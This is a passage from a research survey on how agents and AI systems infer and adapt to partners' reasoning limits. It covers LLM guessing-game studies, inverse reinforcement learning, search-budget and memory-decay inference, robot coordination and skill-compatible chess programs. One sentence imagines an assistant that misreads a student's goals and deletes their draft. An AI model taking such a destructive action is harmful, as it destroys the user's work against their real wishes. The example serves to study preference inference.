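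This is weak evidence about reasoning levels. A model trained to be helpful may keep contributing because of that training, however well it understands the game. Teo's results fit this, since models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than models without that training. Lu's agents did change their guesses over repeated rounds. Teo also cites Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, in which capable models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. The fixed level may therefore be a feature of small models from 2024.

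*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the most recent models in any of these tests. Its 20 models include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of its 12 tasks, the models played the guessing game against records of real people's choices. The best models won about 17 percent of sessions. An average player in a group of six would win about as often, so this result would be good in a larger group and poor in a smaller one.

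They also found that, on tasks that involved predicting human behaviour, general-purpose models were better at predicting the average response than at reproducing how much people differ. This weakness matters more for a carrier, whose single partner may be far from average, than in a large guessing game, where only the average counts.

### Games that models have not memorised

Researchers have written about the guessing game for three decades, so a language model may have learned from its training text what people usually guess and which answer wins. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models rely on such knowledge in well-known games and so bypass the limits that shape human choices. If so, a low guess shows good recall but reveals little about the model's reasoning.

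Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, wanted to measure levels of reasoning partly because a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one. They built one new game and altered three known ones to make recall less useful, and they required each level, up to a maximum of 9 or 10, to lead to a different action. Some games in earlier tests do not meet this condition. In one of them, a negotiation game, two players claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-1 player claims whatever the level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player claims whatever the level-1 player leaves, so levels 0 and 2 claim the same items.

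In the new game, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number from 1 to 20. Each player's payoff is their own number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. A level-0 player picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20 and picks 17, for a total of 27. Level 2 picks 14 and level 3 picks 11. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to pick 11. Subtracting 3 again would give 8, for a total of 18, but picking 18 gives a total of 21. The sequence therefore jumps from 11 to 18, and a model that only continues the pattern picks the wrong number.

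Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described or stated the opponent's level, the last three chose exactly the right action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent, mainly because it stopped one level short when the task required more than four levels, although its individual steps were correct.

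In another condition, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past actions. The opponents sometimes chose at random, and the following results are for those that did so least. In the altered version of a game where players request an amount of money, all four models were correct in more than 80 percent of trials. In the ring game, they were correct in 55 to 66 percent. In an auction where the losers also pay their bids, they were correct in only 10 to 18 percent, although most answers were within one level of the right one. In a game about dividing a sum, they were correct in less than 3 percent.

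Some of these errors occurred after the models had correctly inferred the opponent's level. When the opponent was at level 0, the models identified this in their written reasoning but then acted several levels too deep.

Zhang and Sarkar also report that models did better when they wrote down what the opponent might expect of them. This holds within each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was right in 21 percent of the trials where it wrote such statements and 10 percent of the others. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them least often of the four models, in only 6 percent of trials, and still had slightly higher overall accuracy than the rest. Such statements may simply be more common in easier trials.

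In an older experiment, models also had trouble learning an opponent's rule from play. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models from 2024 and early 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and switched to its opponent's last move after a win. On average, people won 6.4 more rounds than this program, while the language models won 6.4 fewer than it did. Against a program with a different rule, however, the models did better than people.

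Current models can therefore carry out many rounds of reasoning about someone else when they know how many are needed. They have more difficulty working out how many rounds the other player uses, and a human partner will not tell them.

### Inability or a low opinion of others

A person who guesses 33.3 may be unable to think of a further round, or may be able to think through ten rounds but believe that the others will pick at random. The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta treat depth of reasoning as partly a choice. In their model, players think one round further only if it seems worth the mental effort, and they may stop short of their own limit if they expect the opponent to reason less deeply. Amanda Friedenberg, Willemien Kets and Terri Kneeland distinguish a limit on someone's ability to reason about others from a limit on how far that person believes others are rational.

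The two-player version of the guessing game rules out the second explanation. If the guesses are x and y, the target is (x + y)/3. This is below the midpoint between them, (x + y)/2, so the lower guess is closer and wins. A guess of 0 can therefore never lose, which makes it what game theorists call weakly dominant. A player's opinion of the opponent makes no difference, so those who guess something else have failed to see this argument.

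Most people miss the shortcut of guessing 0. According to Alekseenko and colleagues, only 10 percent of undergraduates guessed 0 in a two-player experiment, as did only 37 percent of audiences at economics and psychology conferences. However, the test measures whether a player notices this shortcut, which is a different skill from following several rounds of expectations.

The five language models in *Strategizing with AI* also played the two-player game, and none of their 500 explanations included the argument that 0 is safe. GPT-4o sorted the explanations, so its mistakes could affect this count. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 against a conference audience, so it mostly chose 0 or a number close to it without giving the argument. Newer models may well find it.

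Researchers can also separate the explanations by having the same person play against different opponents. If that person guesses lower against a stronger opponent, their earlier guess did not show the limit of their ability. Agranov and colleagues found in 2012 that people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

Barak and Costa-Gomes compared how people play the guessing game against other people and against language models. In April 2024, 72 students in their laboratory played three-player games for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4 to 15 percent. Practice may explain part of this change, because everyone played against people first. In one of the four sessions, students also played the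 human version before any other task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses is no longer statistically significant, and the rise in guesses of 0 is borderline.

Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the language models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. A guess of 0 therefore does not always mean that the player expects deep reasoning.

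Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that students with high strategic ability were more likely to guess 0 against the models. This finding is uncertain, because the difference is not significant at the usual 5 percent level and the paper gives the size of the group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

The students who expected the models to guess 0 were wrong, since both models guessed 50, but the students still won. Against two guesses of 50, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any other guess below 50 would also have won. The outcome therefore gave these students no reason to revise their opinion of the models.

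For *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), Kim asked 28 language models in October 2025 for their guess against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you", 50 times each. Twelve models, including o3 and GPT-5, typically guessed about 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI opponent. Nine more, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also guessed lower against AI models than against humans. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, showed no clear difference or an inconsistent one. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 against everyone.

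For those first 12 models, a guess of 20 against humans is clearly not the limit of their ability. The guess is also sensible, since it would be right for a group that averages 30, close to the first-year economics students' average of 29.3.

Kim calls this adjustment self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves as more rational than other AI models, and other AI models as more rational than humans. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI models is thin. In 13 of the 21 models that adjusted their guesses, the typical guess was the same for "other AI models" and "AI models like you". The small difference in the averages could arise because the words "like you" give a model more information about its opponents. A model could also have learned from its training text that people guess around 20 to 30 and computers guess 0.

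A failure to adjust, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, is harder to interpret because the model may be unable to reason further or may treat all opponents as equally unpredictable. Fehr and Huck found in 2016 that human players below a certain level of cognitive ability did not respond to their opponents' sophistication at all, which suggests a real limit in that group.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the same person's next game. Someone who cannot reason past level 1 will guess about 33 against any opponent. Someone who stops at level 1 only because of a low opinion of the other players will change their guess against an opponent who seems more capable. Some of the Edinburgh students saw a language model as such an opponent. An AI system that has learned about people only from records of how they play each other may therefore mispredict how they will play against it.

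## Inferring limits from behaviour

An observer cannot tell from an agent's actions alone what else it could have done. If the back carrier has taken tables through five doorways and never tipped one to the left, she may be unable to, or tipping left may never have been the best option. Watching her for longer helps only if she reaches a doorway where tipping left is clearly best. If she still tips the table to the right, the observer has to decide whether she failed to find the better option or did not want it.

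### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Computer scientists call the task of working back from behaviour to goals inverse reinforcement learning. They describe goals with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who knows nothing about how an agent plans cannot recover its reward function, however much behaviour the observer sees. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π, and any pair that satisfies

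p(R) = π

explains it perfectly.

For every possible reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all, and three rather silly explanations fit any agent:

- The agent wants nothing and simply behaves as it does.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
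- The agent wants to do anything except what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In the route example, an agent that takes route A could be a one-step planner who would have preferred the rewards on route B. It could also be a perfect planner who likes route A, or a planner who hates route A and always chooses the option it likes least.

More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already give their observer the agent's complete policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation. The theorem's implications for coordination are also limited, because an observer with the complete policy can predict the agent perfectly in that environment without knowing why it acts as it does. But the front carrier still needs to separate goals from planning to know whether a hint would help, and to predict what the back carrier will do in a new kind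 of building.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that the usual advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a few extra lines of code turn a program for the simplest pair that explains the behaviour into a program for the policy. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the three silly explanations, so their programs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

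The argument holds only in a programming language where the extra lines are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the silly ones. They point out that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and that a full account would have to include the size of these effects. Their conjecture seems plausible to me, though nobody has written out such an account and measured its length.

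One of their examples comes from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. An observer could tell which by looking inside Alice's decision process to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

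In practice, people would settle the question by watching Alice play a hand where she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this already relies on assumptions about what people tend to want and how sensibly they pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and argue that humans must share them, because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

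*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who believes that the student overvalues short-term pleasure may infer that the student loves writing through the night. An assistant that made the second inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

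Shah and colleagues examine three assumptions that could prevent such mistakes. The observer can assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, that the person is reasonably good at those tasks, or that the person's goals in some of the tasks are already known. Consistent planning is not enough by itself, because someone who always maximises a reward behaves the same way as someone who always minimises the opposite reward, and both plan consistently. Assuming reasonable competence rules out the person who minimises.

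Known goals are the most useful of these assumptions for finding a limit. In the route example, one choice reveals a fixed planning depth, which the observer can then use to interpret the agent's choices in a task with unknown rewards. This works only if the agent plans to the same depth in both tasks, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

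The researchers tested these ideas on simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some agents were overconfident, some were too cautious, and some saw only nearby rewards. A neural network learned how an agent planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better. A more accurate network might reverse this result.

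The alternative is to assume what kind of limit an agent has and estimate only its size. This makes the problem much easier, but the estimate's accuracy depends on that assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's real one. An observer can therefore infer the wrong reward without any sign that the model is wrong.

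Some ambiguity remains even when the decision model is right. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, if an agent gained a bonus on entering a room and lost it on leaving, its choices would not change, so nobody could detect the bonus by watching. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore aims only for a reward function that leads to the same best responses as the true one. This would be enough for the two carriers, who need to predict each other's movements rather than know everything the other wants. However, observing one fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for this.

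Assuming that an agent is competent does not settle what it will do in a new setting either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. An observer wants to know which one it would choose for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 0 succeeds for 80 percent and treatment 1 for 40 percent. The AI will choose whichever treatment its own model favours, and the observer cannot tell from its past choices which model it has. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out decisions, but in this example the observer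 cannot rule out either treatment.

Knowing an agent's limits can also make its goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent can head for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell from its choice which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns more from this mistake than from the rational choice.

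### Estimating how long an agent searches

Jacob and colleagues assume that an agent chooses by running a known search procedure and stopping when its inference budget runs out. The observer knows the procedure but not the budget. Their latent inference budget model works in four steps:

1. For each decision, the agent draws a budget from a distribution that belongs to its group, such as beginners at chess.
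2. It searches until it has used up the budget and then chooses an action from what it has found.
3. For every possible budget, the observer calculates how probable the observed action would be, and takes an average weighted by how common each budget is in the group.
4. The observer adjusts the goals and the budget distributions until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

Written out, the observer looks for the θ and η that maximise

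Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log Σ_b P(b | η_i) · P(a | s, θ, b)

Here b is a budget, θ describes the goals, which all groups share, and η_i describes the budgets in group i. The outer sums run over the groups and over every situation s and action a in each group's record.

Suppose the observer knows the rewards in the route example and sees one person choose A seven times, C twice and B once. The best-fitting distribution then assigns a probability of 0.7 to a depth of 1, 0.2 to a depth of 2 and 0.1 to a depth of 3. When the rewards are also unknown, the observer has to rely more on the assumption of shared goals, which lets it attribute differences between groups to their budgets.

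Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms so that the observer doesn't need a separate search for each budget in step 3. An anytime algorithm can stop after any step and still give an answer, and each step builds on the one before. A single search of 20 steps therefore produces an answer for every budget from 1 to 20, whereas separate searches would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. In the route example, someone looking three steps ahead has already found what planners of depth 1 and depth 2 would choose.

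The first test used simulated agents in the maze, which had five exits of different value. The observer had to infer these values as well as the agents' search depths. This model predicted 44 percent of actions, and the Boltzmann model predicted 20 percent. Assuming that every agent looked 20 steps ahead gave 16 percent, and assuming no search gave 5 percent.

The model recovered the agents' search depths almost exactly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to poor estimates of what the exits were worth. That can't explain all of the errors, because the agents chose with some randomness, so even an observer with perfect estimates would have mispredicted some actions. These results also don't show whether people search in the way the model assumes.

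The second test used records of 948 colour-naming games, each with about 50 rounds. A speaker and a listener both see three colours, and the speaker describes one for the listener to pick. "Purple" is a poor description if two of the colours are purplish, so a thoughtful speaker might call the bluer one "blue". The budget in this test is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A literal speaker does none, while a speaker with a budget of one considers which colour a literal listener would pick.

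| Model of the speaker | Groups | Target colour predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker | none | 83.3% |
| Boltzmann model | player skill | 83.9% |
| Latent budget | player skill | 84.0% |
| Boltzmann model | difficulty | 83.5% |
| Latent budget | difficulty | 82.7% |

Modelling the budget barely changed accuracy, and when Jacob and colleagues grouped games by difficulty, it did slightly worse than assuming everyone spoke literally. The estimated budgets made the weakest pairs of players look like purely literal speakers and the stronger pairs look like a mixture. Speakers seemed to reason about the listener only in the hardest games. But the researchers measured skill by how often a pair won, which depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

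In the third test, the model predicted people's chess moves. The budget was the number of positions that a search program examined before moving. A neural network trained on about 6 million human moves supplied the program's initial estimates, and the researchers fitted the budgets on about 75,000 moves. Imitation without search predicted 42.06 percent of moves. Fitting a budget for each range of player ratings raised this to 44.17 percent. An existing method, which keeps the amount of search fixed and adjusts how strongly it favours moves that people typically play, reached 43.77 percent.

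An advantage of 0.4 percentage points would make little difference to anyone playing against these people. The estimated budgets are better evidence that the model captured something real. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, even though the model was fitted to each group separately, without information about which groups should search more. Chess avoids most of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the observer can safely assume that both players want to win.

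Someone who wants to help has to make these estimates while the other person is still acting. To infer goals this way, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a program that keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent moves, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit, replaces poor ones, and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. It does not have to solve the whole task for each goal in advance, because it is built on the assumption that the agent has not done so either. The researchers report that it often needed orders of magnitude less computation than a method based on the Boltzmann model.

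### Estimating how fast an agent forgets

A similar approach can track what somebody remembers. In *More Than Irrational* (AAAI 2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model an agent whose memories decay and who makes the best decisions it can with what remains. For example, someone who has forgotten where they left their phone may search several unlikely places. The search is sensible given what they remember, but looks irrational to anyone who saw where they put the phone.

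Their simulated agent starts in a hallway. A room below it contains an object, and each of the two arms at the top of the hallway ends in a different object. The agent earns a reward for reaching the arm with the object that matches the one in the room, and the reward is larger if it gets there quickly. At every step, the agent loses each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. One sighting therefore survives n steps with probability

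(1 − θ)^n

With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22 percent chance of lasting three steps. With three sightings, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 52 percent, so the agent benefits from continuing to look.

The agents learned to behave in ways that suited their memory. An agent with perfect memory glanced at the object and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, the agent stayed to look at the object more times. At θ = 0.7, it set off, forgot, and went back to check again. An agent that forgot everything immediately skipped the room and picked an arm at random.

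To estimate θ, the observer keeps two layers of guesses, a technique known as nested particle filtering. The outer layer contains possible values of θ. For each value, the inner layer contains possible versions of what the agent now remembers. After each action, the program updates both layers:

1. It simulates one more step of forgetting in every imagined memory.
2. It works out what an agent with that memory would believe about the object.
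3. It calculates how likely that agent would be to take the action the observer has just seen.
4. It gives more weight to the memories and the values of θ that made the action likely.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on agents with values of θ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.01 of the true value. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, which is two or three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the program took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because agents with these values often act alike.

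They also built an assistant that could remind the agent of the object for a small penalty, or tell it where to go for a larger one. The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and some directions to moderately forgetful agents, mostly just before they had to choose an arm. When θ was 0.9 or higher, it relied more on directions, since the agent would probably forget a reminder immediately.

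These users were all simulated, and the conditions favoured the observer. The program was given the workings of the maze, what the agent had seen, and the exact rule by which the agent forgot. The true value of θ was always one of the program's 11 candidate values. Zhu and colleagues accept that their simple rule is probably insufficient for realistic agents. The agents had also learned to allow for their own forgetfulness. A person who overestimates their memory would not go back to check, so the program might wrongly infer that their memory is good.

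People also get better at a task as they repeat it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning how people depart from optimal behaviour assume that a person's policy stays fixed. A person who stops checking the room may have found a way to remember the object, such as saying its name aloud, without any change in how fast their memories fade.

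### Learning from a partner's compensation

When two agents work together, one may hide the other's limit by making up for it. Suppose two agents are carrying a table through a door and the back carrier cannot step to the left. The front carrier can swing the front end round so that the table still goes through. An observer who watches only the table, or only the back carrier, may notice nothing unusual. The front carrier's detour is evidence of the limit, because the front carrier would have little reason to make it if the back carrier could step left.

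Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that the back carrier can and cannot step left. At this doorway, she does not step left. This was certain if she cannot and had a probability of 50 percent if she can, so her behaviour alone makes the odds 2 to 1 that she cannot, a probability of 67 percent. The front carrier also swings wide, which has a probability of 80 percent if the back carrier cannot step left and 10 percent if she can. This multiplies the odds by 8, to 16 to 1, and raises the probability that she cannot step left to 94 percent.

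Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, apply this reasoning to robots. A helper watches a robot with an unknown limit carry an object together with another robot, the demonstrator. The helper then takes the demonstrator's place and has to carry the object past obstacles that were not there before. For each candidate limit c, the helper predicts what both robots would do and updates its belief in c:

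P(c | record) ∝ P(c) · Π_t P(d_t | s_t, c) · P(a_t | s_t, c)

Here d_t is the demonstrator's action at time t, a_t is the limited robot's action and s_t is the situation. The probabilities come from a Boltzmann model extended to two agents. Each robot tends to choose actions that work well given what the other is likely to do, and the limited robot never chooses an action that c forbids. Since each robot's predicted behaviour depends on the other's, the method updates the two predictions in turn, over several rounds. A candidate scores well only if it explains both robots' behaviour. The full method also averages over how reliably each robot picks good actions. Where the calculation would take too long, neural networks estimate the score.

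The researchers simulated three tasks. In the simplest, two agents push the ends of a rod on a flat surface, and one can push only within a certain range of directions. In the other two, a pair of robot arms carries a beam, first from fixed bases and then from mobile ones. The limits in these two tasks affect how far or how fast a joint can move and, for the mobile robots, also which directions the base can travel in. The helper chose from 2,665 candidate limits for the rod, 172 for the fixed arms and 475 for the mobile arms.

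Watching the demonstrator usually made the helper's description of the limit more accurate. With the fixed arms, the description contained about half as many errors when the helper used both robots' actions rather than the limited robot's alone, whether it had watched one demonstration or eight. With the mobile arms, the error rate after eight demonstrations was 0.9 percent with both robots' actions and 4.2 percent with the limited robot's alone. For the rod, the demonstrator's actions made a clear difference only in the first one or two demonstrations, after which the limited agent's own behaviour was enough.

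The next table shows how often the robots reached the goal on the new tasks. Each result comes from 27 trials, with three limits, three tasks and three random seeds.

| What the helper knew about the limit | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true limit | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Limit inferred from both robots | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Limit inferred by an earlier method | 55.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
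| Nothing from the demonstrations | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |

When the helper had to infer the limit instead of knowing it, it succeeded in one fewer trial out of 27 with the rod, one fewer with the fixed arms and two fewer with the mobile arms. Most of the remaining failures with the mobile arms also occurred when the helper knew the true limit, so they probably come from the planning. A helper that only learned to copy the demonstrator never succeeded on the new tasks, because the demonstrator had never had to steer round an obstacle.

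The comparison with the earlier method needs some care because that method uses only the movements of the robots and the object, not the actions each robot chose. With the fixed arms, the earlier method's error rate was 7.4 percent, the same as the helper would get by always guessing that the arm had no limit.

The zero for fixed arms in the last row is also hard to interpret. That helper planned for the whole range of limits the partner might have, rather than assuming a healthy partner, and it failed even without obstacles. With the rod, the uninformed helper did assume a partner without limits, and it succeeded every time on open ground and about half the time among obstacles. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a limit can go unnoticed in one task and matter in the next.

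These limits are physical rather than cognitive, and all the partners were simulated robots. Ye and colleagues gave the helper the behavioural model, the goals, the physics and a finite list of limits that included the true one. They used the same behavioural model to generate the demonstrations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a helper could learn a person's limits in this way.

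Compensation could also reveal cognitive limits, although this experiment did not test that. A colleague who writes down a door code for someone, instead of saying it aloud, may have learned that this person forgets numbers. But the inference works only if the colleague is right. In Ye and colleagues' model, the demonstrator always acts on the partner's true limit. If someone wrote everything down for an older coworker out of prejudice, an observer using this method would still conclude that the coworker has a poor memory.

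## Choosing actions that a weaker partner can follow

Suppose the front carrier has worked out that the back carrier cannot see the door frame. The quickest way through is to swing the table round in one movement, but the back carrier has to step sideways at exactly the right moment, and if she is late, the table hits the frame. Going in slowly and straight takes longer, but she can do her part without seeing the door, so the front carrier should probably choose that way.

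An agent is skill-compatible if it acts so that a weaker partner can take over and still do well. Skill-compatibility differs from strength, which is how well the agent does alone, and from imitation, since an agent that copies a weaker partner also copies her mistakes.

The best action can depend on who acts next. Suppose an expert and a novice share one side in a game of chess. A sharp move wins 95 percent of the time if the expert plays the rest of the game and 40 percent if the novice does. A quiet move wins 80 percent of the time with the expert and 70 percent with the novice. If the expert plays on with probability q, the chances of winning are

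sharp: 0.95q + 0.40(1 − q)

quiet: 0.80q + 0.70(1 − q)

An expert playing alone has q = 1 and should choose the sharp move. At q = 1/2, the sharp move wins 67.5 percent of the time and the quiet move 75 percent. The sharp move is better only when q is above 2/3.

Chess players already have this problem when they take advice from an engine, a program that calculates strong moves. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), the sequences of moves engines recommend are often beyond the cognitive limits of most players, especially beginners.

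### Mixed teams in chess

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess programs for two games in which a strong and a weak player share a side. In the tag game, a fair coin toss before each move decides which of them makes it, and they cannot consult each other. In "hand and brain", which people also play, the strong player is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak player is the hand and chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks worse moves because they suit his partner better.

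The weak player was Maia, a program trained to predict the moves of human players at a given level. The main version learned from players rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile there. The standard strong player was Leela, an open-source version of the chess program AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself. Hamade and colleagues estimate its rating at about 3050, which is superhuman. In each match, a team of Leela and Maia played against a team of Maia and one of three new programs:

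- The tree agent searches ahead, but relies only on Maia's predictions of which moves are likely and who will win. It therefore explores the continuations that a player like Maia would choose.
- The expector considers how the next two coin tosses might fall, predicts what each player would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
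- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

For the tag game, the expector's rule is

m* = argmax over m of ¼ · Σ_s w(m, s)

where m is a move, s is one of the four possible results of the two tosses, and w is the chance of winning that follows. The expector needs a model of every other player in the game, and a strong engine to calculate w.

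The table shows each program's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win, so 50 percent means an even match. Hamade and colleagues report slightly different figures in two places for the expector and the attuned agent in hand and brain, so the table gives both.

| Strong player | Tag game against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
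| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55.0% or 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% or 56.0% | 12.5% (tag version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three programs beat Leela in both team games but lost badly to it in ordinary chess, so strength cannot explain their success in the team games. Similarity to the partner cannot explain it either, because a second Maia did far worse than Leela in the strong player's place.

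One variant of the attuned agent was stronger than the original but less skill-compatible. The original learned from the moves of both Leela and Maia. Hamade and colleagues trained the variant on Leela's moves alone, and its score against Leela in ordinary chess rose to 36.5 percent, but its score in the tag game fell to 52 percent.

### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent

To find out where the advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move in the tag game reduced the player's chance of winning. The expector played slightly worse than Leela, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points per move compared with Leela's 1.16. But the expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. This 0.84-point difference between the partners was four times the 0.21-point difference between the strong players.

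This gap could come from helping the partner, as the word "skill-compatible" suggests, but also from leading the weak player on Leela's team into mistakes. Hamade and colleagues call this tricking, and all three programs did it. The weak opponent's next move lost 1.38 points more when it followed a move by the expector than when it followed a move by the expector's partner. The expector and the tree agent also helped their partners more than Leela helped its own, but the attuned agent did not.

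They then built one version of the expector that could only trick the weak opponent and another that could only help its partner. The tricking version looked one move ahead, so it took no account of its partner's next turn. The helping version assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it set no traps. Tricking alone scored 62.5 percent and helping alone 57.0 percent. In a task without a weak opponent, such as getting a table through a door, only the helping part is useful, so the 57.0 percent is a better guide than the 66.5 percent to how much skill-compatibility helps a partner.

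The tree agent and the attuned agent also helped their partners indirectly. Their partners made better moves than Leela's partner even when neither strong player had moved in the previous two turns. The two agents seem to have steered the game towards positions that suited their side's weak player. The expector did not have this effect, which makes sense because it plans only two moves ahead.

In hand and brain, the most successful program, the tree agent, made its partner Maia's moves about 0.2 points worse on average than the moves Maia would have made alone. The tree agent seems to have gained by making the game harder for the other team. When it prompted Maia to change its move, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their reply, compared with 3.8 when Leela prompted the change.

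Going along with the partner is not enough, though. The tree agent named the type of piece that Maia would have moved anyway more often than Leela did, which led Hamade and colleagues to test the extreme case by letting Maia play without a brain. Maia alone scored 40 percent against the team of Leela and Maia, so a strong brain's corrections helped the team more than sometimes confusing the hand hurt it.

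### A different partner

In the matches so far, each program played with the partner it was designed for. Hamade and colleagues also designed programs for a stronger Maia, trained on players rated 1900, and then swapped the two Maias between the programs. The table shows the scores against Leela's team, which had the same version of Maia as the program it faced.

| Program and game | Designed for 1100, playing with 1900 | Designed for 1900, playing with 1100 |
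|---|---|---|
| Tree agent, tag | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Expector, tag | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Attuned agent, tag | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Tree agent, hand and brain | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Expector, hand and brain | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Attuned agent, hand and brain | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Programs that overestimated the weak players still won, sometimes narrowly, while programs that underestimated them lost in three of the six cases. Hamade and colleagues suggest that a program designed for weaker players takes more risks to exploit their mistakes, and that this backfires when a stronger player doesn't make those mistakes. This explanation involves the weak opponent as much as the partner, so it may not apply to tasks without an opponent.

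The kind of mistakes a partner makes also matters, not only its level of skill. When the weak player was a version of the engine Stockfish set to play as well as Maia 1100, the expector and the attuned agent designed for Maia each scored only 44 percent. Stockfish makes different mistakes from Maia, and a program that had learned to account for Maia's mistakes did worse than one that ignored its partner.

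The results were better with 23 models that each imitated one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. An expector that used the general Maia closest to that player's rating had a median score of 53.3 percent and clearly beat Leela's team in 18 cases. It could do much better if it used the model of the particular player instead. For one player rated 1650, this raised the score from 57 to 68 percent.

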